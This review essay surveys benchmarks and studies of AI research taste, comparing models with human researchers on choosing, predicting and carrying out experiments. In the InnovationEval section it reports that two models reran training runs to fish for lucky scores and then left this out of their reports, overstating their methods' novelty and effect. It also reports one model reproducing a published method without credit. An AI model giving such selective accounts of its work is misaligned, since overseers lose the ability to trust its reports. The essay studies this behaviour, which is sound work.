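GPT-5.4 scored about 82% on Tong and colleagues' citation pairs without special training, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% on TASTE. Abstracts usually include results and proposals cannot, which probably explains part of this difference. Results cannot explain all of it, however, because Gong and colleagues' trained models predicted journal tiers fairly well from research questions and their framing alone.

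Citations also depend heavily on how many people work on a subject, which a model can often infer from the title. Every proposal in TASTE came from empirical AI safety research, so the subject was less useful for predicting the researchers' judgments. They were judging whether a particular experiment would teach them something important, which is hard to predict from the topic's popularity.

The right answers in TASTE are noisier too, because each comes from one person, whereas a citation count combines the choices of many. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the researchers share an underlying view of which proposal is better, and that each independently reports it with probability q. Two of them then agree with probability:

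q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77, which gives q ≈ 0.87

A model that scores 60% against such answers would match the shared view about 64% of the time, while a single researcher would match it 87% of the time. Noise in the answers therefore lowers everyone's score but does not explain why the models scored lower than the researchers.

More feedback from experts might help, since the models in TASTE used information about novelty and importance differently from the researchers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 went from 59% with the scoring guide alone to 66% when it was also given examples of the researchers' judgments, but Fable 5 did not improve and Opus 5 got worse. In their explanations, the models often relied on crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked, so they seem to have learned more from the examples about individual preferences than about what makes a proposal good.

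## How well AI predicts results and chooses experiments on a given problem

TASTE scored models against researchers' preferences, which may be wrong. Once a problem is chosen, models' judgments can be tested more strictly by running the experiments to see which were right.

Choosing experiments well starts with predicting their results. If the Swahili researcher could predict that a model would do worse after reading the text sixteen times than after reading it four times, she could skip the sixteen-time version and use the computing power on a question whose answer she couldn't guess. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that most research agents still decide which ideas to keep by running every candidate, so good predictions could save a lot of computing power.

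### Predicting which idea works better

BrainBench (2024) was an early test in neuroscience. Language models changed the results in the abstracts of published papers, leaving the background and method alone. The models being tested were better than human experts at picking out the real abstract. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) object in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that the task is easy, since even a small 7-billion-parameter model gets more than 80% right after extra training. An altered abstract may also contain small inconsistencies that give it away, clues that a researcher choosing an experiment doesn't have.

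Wen and colleagues' own test is closer to a real choice. A model reads descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, and predicts which one wins on more of a set of benchmarks. The answers come from results in conference papers, which 16 students checked. A model could repeat a result from its training data, so each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1. The model could search for papers, but only those from before that date.

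Without special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues, like Tong and colleagues, counted a pair as correct only if the model answered correctly in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4.1 may therefore have had some skill that its inconsistency hid, although Wen and colleagues consider its score no better than guessing. After training on 6,000 older pairs with known outcomes, GPT-4.1 scored 77%. The same training raised the score of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, only from 45% to 54%.

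To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 difficult pairs about language models and recruited 25 researchers. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it:

| Judge | Right out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with search | 29 | 64.4% |

With so few pairs, a lead of seven over the majority vote could be due to chance. The researchers were also a weak baseline. Each agreed with their own group's majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had flipped coins. They therefore had little shared foresight about these pairs for the vote to combine.

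Wen and colleagues then looked for shortcuts the system might be using. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not bias its predictions toward them. But when they sorted the pairs by 289 features suggested by a language model, such as how specialized an idea was, accuracy averaged 81% where the feature favored the right answer and 69% where it favored the wrong one. The system evidently relied somewhat on such features, though some of them may be legitimate predictors of which ideas work.

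Testing on unpublished ideas is the best protection against leaked answers. Wen and colleagues had 33 pairs of unpublished ideas from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system correctly predicted which idea would do better in 21 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. If the figure is accurate, the predictions would be useful for choosing which ideas to carry out.

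Later projects have mostly used the same approach. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training language models on 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a small model that learns from logs of past runs to predict a program's output before it runs. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, the best predictions about research ideas still come from models trained on past outcomes.

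A system can learn to exploit a predictor's errors, as Lin and colleagues found, so better predictions do not automatically lead to better choices. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) therefore also tests whether improved forecasts help select better experiments under a fixed budget.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

A researcher who wants to skip an experiment needs to know how reliable a prediction of its result is. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably AI models make such predictions, using 405 questions about real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. All the questions came from papers published after March 31, 2025, when the models' training data had already ended. Some were multiple choice and others required a number or a written explanation, so guessing rarely worked.

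The 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts could tell which of their answers were likely to be right. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome was impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they rated the outcome.

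A laboratory that skips 20 experiments because experts consider the results highly predictable will be wrong about roughly 4 of them, compared with roughly 16 if it skips 20 on a model's advice.

The models were also poor at identifying which background facts they needed. Facts that experts selected raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while facts that the models wrote themselves often lowered it. Sehwag and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so both weaknesses may have shrunk.

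### TasteVal

Prediction is only one part of choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tests how well AI models handle the whole cycle of designing an experiment, interpreting the result and deciding what to do next. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data, training language models and making a model resist harmful requests. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret so that models cannot learn the answers from the internet.

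They did publish one task that they left out of the test. The researcher selects 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages, and a fixed program trains a small model on the selection. The score measures how well that model predicts good text in the nine languages, weighted equally. The pool contains about 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. Giving every language an equal share would mean training on the Zulu text between four and five times, so the researcher has to decide how much repetition is worthwhile, much as in the Swahili project.

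The model under test, called the Researcher, can read the data and search the web, but it describes experiments rather than running them. A second system, called the Coder, runs them on a single H100, an advanced AI chip, and reports the results without interpreting them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8.

Human experts took the Researcher's place under the same conditions. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, whichever came first. Thinking used no chip time. The Researcher saw how each solution scored on one set of data, but the final score was based on a second, hidden set.

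The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each model made six attempts per task and all six counted, so the comparison favors the experts.

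### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach it

Jaffe and Sherburn compare the expert and the model at the worse of their two final scores. If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a final score that the model passes after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead takes all 40 hours to reach a final score that the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. They combine multipliers across attempts and tasks with a geometric mean, so 4 and 0.25 average to 1.

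Comparing a model with the experts works poorly when its level is very different from theirs. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the human scale. They also report how good the final solutions were, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1. The table gives some of the results:

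| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31 to 1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
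| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with less than half the chip time, and it is the only model in the table whose multiplier has an interval entirely above 1. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies greatly between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure.

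The models acting as the Researcher never saw the code, which could have held them back. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both the Researcher's and the Coder's jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only directed the Coder, so separating the roles apparently made little difference.

### Faster progress in speed than in final scores

The best models' compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). If the faster pace continued and applied to research at leading companies, some forecasts of AI progress would move considerably earlier. But final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) and show no clear acceleration.

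The two trends can differ this much because scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of her final score after 10 hours and her full final score after 40. A model that finishes at 90% of her final score gets a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. A model that scores 11% higher than that matches her final score and gets a multiplier of 1, which is four times as large.

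The two measures are useful for different purposes. The multiplier matters to a laboratory short of chip time, which benefits greatly from getting the same result in half the time. It does not show that models find much better solutions than people, and the final scores suggest that the models' lead in solution quality is small. The multiplier also measures time on one chip, so a multiplier of 2 does not mean that a laboratory could do equally well with half as many chips running at once.

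### How models and experts used their experiments

The experts handled noise better than the models. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The Swahili researcher trained one copy of her model three times for the same reason. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from a different random starting point, so it was more likely to treat a chance improvement as a real one.

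The experts usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 combined several training runs in a single experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway through. Experts proposed an average of 49 experiments per attempt, about twice as many as the leading models. The models still got better results from their chip time, so their other choices must have outweighed these habits.

Thinking for longer probably helps. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This raised the multiplier by a further 38% on six of the tasks, although the increase could be due to chance. The model often wrote numerical predictions before seeing results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, which are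 good habits in human researchers too.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model with web access classify 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. It classified each one as a tuned version of an existing recipe, a combination of published methods, or a modification of a published method, and found no newly invented components. There were also none in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts invented nothing new either. Of their final solutions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications, so the result does not show that people have an originality that models lack. Forty hours of chip time may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not require it.

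### Whether TasteVal measures more than optimization

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures skill at raising a score, which is only a small part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They write that models' progress so far "has relied on shallow and moderate optimization", meaning adjusting settings and adapting known methods. They designed the tasks to be easy to verify, and scoring a solution typically takes less than 10 minutes. Researchers at leading AI companies rarely have such a clear measure of success and often have to devise one.

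The comparison with people is fair for this kind of work because the experts had the same clear scores, but it is weaker evidence about research in which deciding what to measure is the hard part. To test how much the clear score matters, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the tasks to reveal to the Researcher that a score existed, but not its value or how it was calculated. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

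With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The experts also had the visible score and would presumably have done worse without it, so we can't tell from these figures whether people cope better than models when the goal is vague. The models' behavior is more informative. Both almost always built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble its guess about the hidden data, which shows sensible experimental taste. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly.

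### Predicting scores in TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn also used TasteVal to test prediction, with 1,173 experiments selected from 120 attempts at four tasks. For each experiment, a model read the task, the experiment's description and the earlier experiments in the same attempt with their scores, then predicted the experiment's score. The experiments had never been public, so the models could not have memorized the results.

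The main measure divides a model's prediction error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt. If scores had been changing by 0.02 on average and the prediction is off by 0.01, the normalized error is 0.5. Always predicting that the score will stay the same gives an average normalized error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would average at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different scores.

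The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. Their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, and if the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. The models' compute multipliers rose much faster over the same period. Choosing good experiments apparently doesn't require accurate numerical predictions, perhaps because knowing which option is most likely to help is often enough. Jaffe and Sherburn did not ask the experts to make the same predictions, so nobody knows whether people would do better.

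### Next steps in real research sessions

TasteVal's problems are well defined, but Anthropic compared Claude with its own researchers on problems from everyday work, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. When the researcher had taken a detour, the best model, Mythos Preview, proposed a better next step 64% of the time. When the researcher's choice was already strong, Anthropic's models improved on it only about 20% of the time.

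Together, the two figures show how often researchers would have to make weak choices before a model did better overall. Suppose that both percentages apply to the same model, and that a share w of the researchers' choices are weak. The model's proposal is better in half of all cases when:

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.50, which gives w ≈ 0.68

Following the model every time would improve on the researchers' choices in fewer than half of cases, unless about two-thirds of those choices were weak. Experienced researchers probably make far fewer weak choices than that. The model could still be valuable as a second opinion, as long as the researcher can recognize a better suggestion.

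The judge was another copy of Claude, so it may have favored proposals similar to those it would have written. Given the 20% figure, however, it did not simply prefer anything a model wrote.

### Automated researchers compared with human experts

Anthropic has also compared people with agents that carry out research from proposal to result. The problem was how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power, but their result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

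*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports a larger comparison covering ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, such as flattering users, deceiving them or complying with disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested each method with about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and shared what they found.

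Chen and colleagues scored a method on several benchmarks. For each one, they calculated:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a model's score from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, so it scored zero unless it improved the model's score on every benchmark. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was rejected.

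For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours, and Chen and colleagues carried out the ideas. On all seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On three of these problems, no human idea both preserved general abilities and scored above zero.

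This comparison favors the agents in two ways, so it does not show that they have better taste than the researchers. The agents learned from each result and tried again, whereas the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers submitted about four ideas per problem. If human and AI ideas came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and suggest having agents find promising methods and people refine them.

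However, the agents' top method on each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen, so their gains were not just an effect of picking the highest score. In a separate trial, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 prepared safety training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The agent had been optimizing the score on this same audit, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did.

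Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could help by choosing where to start. In 30 new runs, they gave the agents one of the human ideas and told them to carry it out faithfully before improving or replacing it. In 30 other runs, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Giving a team of five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

A better starting point seems to matter little when an attempt takes half an hour and a benchmark scores it, because the agents can soon abandon a poor one. This supports the view that search can replace some experimental taste, but the starting point could matter much more if each attempt took months. Both groups of agents had also read the same survey of human research, so the experiment tested only whether they needed an expert's suggestion in addition to those human ideas.

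On their own, the agents chose a narrow range of methods. On flattery, 98% of their methods used one basic approach, which dominates the published research. On power-seeking, 95% did. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that a language model rated as sufficiently novel, the winning methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate audit, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. As in the study of weak supervision, people chose the problems and the measures of success before the agents began.

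## How well AI agents choose problems and ideas of their own

When an agent chooses its own research subject, neither the agent nor the people testing it have a score that measures how good the choice was. Some testers compare the agent's proposals with projects that human researchers chose, some ask experts to rate the proposals, and some carry out the ideas.

### Predicting what a community will work on

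*IdeaTaste*, by Shanshan Zhong and colleagues, is the largest comparison of agents' choices with human ones. Agents built on six language models searched the literature available by the end of 2025 in four areas of AI and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers compared these with 11,566 papers that people released in the same areas between January and August 2026.

A language model summarized each paper and proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged, heading by heading, whether a human paper had a match among the five most similar proposals. In the Swahili example, a proposal to add machine-translated text would match the researcher's project on the problem (too little Swahili text) but not on the approach. Rare matches count for more, because each heading has the weight:

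weight = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading)

In machine learning systems research, 28% of human-written papers match another paper on the problem and 4% match on the approach, so the problem gets a weight of 1.8 and the approach a weight of 4.6.

Human researchers also choose different ideas from one another, so Zhong and colleagues measured a human level by scoring each 2026 paper against the other 2026 papers. The human level for ideas was only about 12%. The agents reached 18% of that level on average, or about 2% of the weighted content of the human papers. They did somewhat better at citing the same literature, reaching 26% of the human level.

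The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because each human paper could match any of up to 5,187 others, whereas a group of agents normally wrote 300 proposals. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap by enlarging the groups for two of the models until there were as many proposals as human papers, up to 17 times the original number. Matching rose slowly and leveled off well below the human level, so the smaller number of proposals explains only part of the gap.

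People could also react to what happened in 2026, including one another's papers, while the agents could search only older work. Some of the human level may therefore come from people following the same news rather than from shared taste. But the four models released in 2026, which may have been trained on some of the papers, reached only 14% of the human level on ideas, compared with 26% for the two older models. All six were weaker than the best models of the time.

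### Directions and approaches

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents can find the directions a community works on but seldom arrive at its concrete approaches. As part of their evidence, they counted the tasks covered by human papers on automated research and by an equal number of proposals on the subject from DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents. The human papers covered 200 tasks. The proposals covered 192, but only when each agent had an assigned topic and could consult the others' proposals. Agents that chose their own topics covered 36.

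The agents covered most of the community's directions only after someone else had assigned them. When the agents chose their own directions, they concentrated on a few, as Averroes Labs' agents did.

The matches under each heading are also less clear than the conclusion suggests. These are the figures for machine learning systems, with assigned topics and shared proposals:

| Source of the match | Human papers matched on problem | Human papers matched on approach |
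|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 28.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.1% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Approaches are more specific than problems, so even people rarely match on them. Llama 4 Scout reached 43% of the human level on problems and 32% on approaches, a fairly small difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further behind on approaches, but it had already missed nearly all the problems.

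### Whether agents should match the community

A proposal that nobody else pursued might be a bad idea or an excellent one, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. Eleven experienced reviewers assessed 96 of the models' proposals and 96 of the human papers for them, without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, whose proposals matched the most human ideas, received the lowest average rating of the six models, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the highest, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Yet with assigned topics and shared proposals, it matched the fewest human ideas of any model in all four areas. Each model had only 16 proposals in the review, so the ratings are rough, but they give no reason to think that a model with more matches has better taste.

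One of the paper's examples shows that an AI proposal that differs from the human researchers' approach isn't necessarily worse. Some large models consist of many parts called experts and use only a few at a time, and fetching an expert that is not in fast memory causes delays. Human researchers retrained the component that picks the experts so that it favored recently used ones. An AI instead proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts it would need, so that they could be fetched early. The proposal counts as a miss on the approach, although the comparison doesn't show which method works better.

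The reviewers' scores for unmatched proposals are more useful here. Zhong and colleagues report that these proposals fell further behind unmatched human papers on expected success (26 points) than matched proposals fell behind their human counterparts (15 points). They infer that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions and not opportunities that people had overlooked. However, comparing the two groups of proposals directly gives a smaller difference:

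| AI proposals | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| With a human match | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| Without a human match | 37.9 | 46.6 |

With 48 proposals in each group, chance could explain either gap.

The human papers also had an advantage in the review. Published papers are mostly projects that worked, and their abstracts often mention results. That would especially raise their scores for expected success, where the proposals trailed most. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers were AI-generated, so any prejudice against AI could have affected the ratings. The review is still moderate evidence that these models' ideas were worse on average than published ones, since the proposals scored lower on every measure of quality.

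### Good designs for less interesting questions

The best models look much better in a test from political science, at least on one half of the job. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (November 2026) introduced SnyderBench, named after Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who advised Hall's doctoral work. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers and then made 15 attempts. Together, the models produced more than 260 usable proposals.

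Language models and doctoral students in American politics then made blind comparisons between each proposal and a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer. The second judgment is close to a test of problem selection.

Early models designed studies badly, tending to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in many other ways. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Nearly all the models released from January 2026 onward beat Snyder's more than half the time. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule separates people into groups much as an experimenter would. For example, districts that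 a party barely won are similar to districts that it barely lost.

The newer models' questions still mostly lost to Snyder's. Hall and Myers are unsure how to interpret this, because the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. They suggest that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in a field like theirs, or that people may value a question because a person asked it. The second explanation is doubtful because the graders didn't know who wrote each question, unless they could tell from the style.

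The lack of agreement doesn't make the models' losses meaningless either. Suppose that every grader prefers Snyder's question 65% of the time, independently of the others. Two graders will then agree on:

0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of pairs

This is barely above the 50% expected by chance, although graders can appear to agree on almost nothing and still prefer one side overall. But it would be very hard to train a model on such judgments, or to show that a model had surpassed Snyder at choosing questions. Agreement was similarly low among the AI safety researchers in TASTE, at 53% before they discussed the proposals.

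The result for designs also needs some caution. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and the models could use methods that political scientists adopted later. A condensed paper also leaves out details that might have persuaded a grader, and a proposal can rely on data that don't exist.

### Why the two tests disagree

SnyderBench finds the models strong on designs and weak on questions, while IdeaTaste finds them closer to people on problems than on approaches. Much of this disagreement comes from what each test counts as success. IdeaTaste measures agreement with people's choices, so an approach better than theirs counts as a miss, and a dull problem counts as a match if people also chose it. SnyderBench measures quality, so a better design wins and a dull question loses, regardless of how many political scientists study it. An agent that picks popular problems and solves them in unusual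 ways would therefore do poorly on approaches in IdeaTaste and on questions in SnyderBench.

SnyderBench and IdeaTaste also tested different models. SnyderBench included the strongest models available, and the models in it released before 2026 mostly lost on design, so the weaker designs in IdeaTaste may reflect weaker models. TasteVal also suggests that models have recently improved at design, since the best ones matched or beat experts at experiments on a fixed problem.

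Results probably also depend on the field. Political science has fairly explicit standards for credible causal studies, and a reader can check many of them from the written design. But nobody can be sure that a new way of training or running a model works until somebody builds it. This difference would explain why reviewers in IdeaTaste marked the proposals down most for expected success, and why a design can do well in SnyderBench before anyone has tried to obtain the data.

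### From idea to result

Si and colleagues have studied both how experts rate AI research ideas and what happens when people carry them out. Their first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), involved more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote ideas on assigned topics, and others rated those ideas and AI-written ones without knowing the source. The AI ideas averaged about 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.8 for the human ideas.

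In a follow-up study, 43 researchers each received a human or AI idea at random, spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. When other researchers reviewed the papers, the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. Zhong and colleagues write that the AI ideas' early advantage narrowed once the ideas were carried out.

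People carried out both kinds of idea, so poor implementation by AI cannot explain the difference. The problem was the choice of idea, and the first set of reviewers missed it. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the drop may be different for newer models. The study is still a good reason to distrust high ratings for untested ideas, including those in SnyderBench.

### Rediscovering a training method

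Other studies give an agent a whole project. This makes failures harder to trace, because a bad result can come from a poor idea, faulty code or a misreading of the data. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, helps somewhat to separate these causes.

The test measures whether models can find something as good as a recent human invention they have not seen. The invention in the first version was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to devise a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. They had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

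On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing technique, but it made training much slower. After comparing scores at similar training times and excluding gains that the task's rules didn't allow, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models then misrepresented their work in their final reports. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote while working that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures. Sol's report left them out. Both reports also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect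 or were not new. A laboratory using such agents would have to check every result, which would remove much of the benefit.

The idea therefore failed first, then the reporting. Execution was also a problem, as tests of models that already knew the answer show. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without mentioning where it came from, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Since SDPO works, either the model's code was faulty or it drew the wrong conclusion from its results. One of Epoch AI's interviewees had worried about this ambiguity in 2024. Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper's text.

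However, the human result in this comparison is a single success that Epoch AI picked after it had been published. Many capable teams that use 3,000 hours of chip time to look for a better training method presumably find nothing as good. A score of 15% therefore shows that the agents did not match an unusually good human result, but not that they did worse than a typical researcher would have. This choice of comparison may explain why agents using their own ideas did far better than people in Anthropic's work on weak supervision, which compared them with two researchers' ordinary attempts rather than a published breakthrough.

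### Open questions and complete papers

InnovationEval still gave the agents a number to improve. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reported a test without one, called a shadow evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two papers that had not yet come out, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors then judged the agents' work. They knew the difficulties well because they had spent months on the same questions.

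The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. People had supplied the questions and the code ran, so the agents' mistakes were in judging which experiments would answer the questions and what the results meant.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail this way. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the judges knew an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. They also note that they are known for a particular position in the debate over whether AI will improve itself into superintelligence. They recruited collaborators who did not all share that position and reported where the team disagreed.

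The AI Scientist, by the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, seems to have met a higher standard. The original 2024 version wrote complete papers, starting from code that people had supplied. In 2025, the developers submitted three papers by its successor to a workshop at the ICLR conference, with the organizers' consent. Reviewers scored one high enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as planned.

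This is better evidence that the system can carry out research than that it has research taste. The accepted paper tested a technique the system had chosen, which was meant to help neural networks combine what they have learned in new ways. The technique didn't help, and the system interpreted that result correctly. The workshop was about negative results, so the failure didn't prevent acceptance. People had also picked the three papers from a larger set, and the developers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

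Problems with an agent's research can also be hard to see in the finished paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) used a setup called ResearchArena to test agents on the whole process, from finding an idea to writing the paper. An automated reviewer scored the papers, and a second kind of review also examined the code and other files behind them. The second review exposed three kinds of failure, so the study concludes that the automated reviewer's scores are not trustworthy by themselves. It also concludes that computing power was not what limited the agents. Failures found by examining the files are mostly failures of execution or reporting. Checking a paper against its own code cannot show whether the agents also chose poor questions.

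### Deciding what to measure

METR's staff have tried a smaller task that still requires a choice of problem. In their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) went beyond METR's usual tasks, which a computer can mostly score. The length of the usual tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long people take, had been doubling about every four months. The new tasks included designing an evaluation of AI systems, with METR's researchers grading the design. The agent has to decide what is worth measuring and how, and the graders are people who would use a good design.

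According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. According to the same article, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true only if the bar is lower than an evaluation METR would use, or if the first refers mainly to older models. Either way, the models improved within a year at a task that depends heavily on problem selection, though from a low level.

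In another of the new tasks, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task tests judgment of finished work rather than choice of a problem, but it also has no answer that a computer can check. Similarly, OpenAI found in its own data that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the tasks in METR's original set, which are easier to check. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

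## Whether AI can originate new research paradigms

An AI system could choose good problems within a field without ever changing what the field considers a good problem. Some of the best-known scientists did change those standards, and many people who doubt that AI will acquire research taste have these scientists in mind.

### Normal science and changes of paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its current meaning of a framework that a field shares. He called work within a paradigm "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles, because researchers expect a solution to exist and know roughly what one would look like. They usually set aside results that don't fit the paradigm. If serious ones accumulate, the field may enter a crisis, and some researchers may adopt a rival framework.

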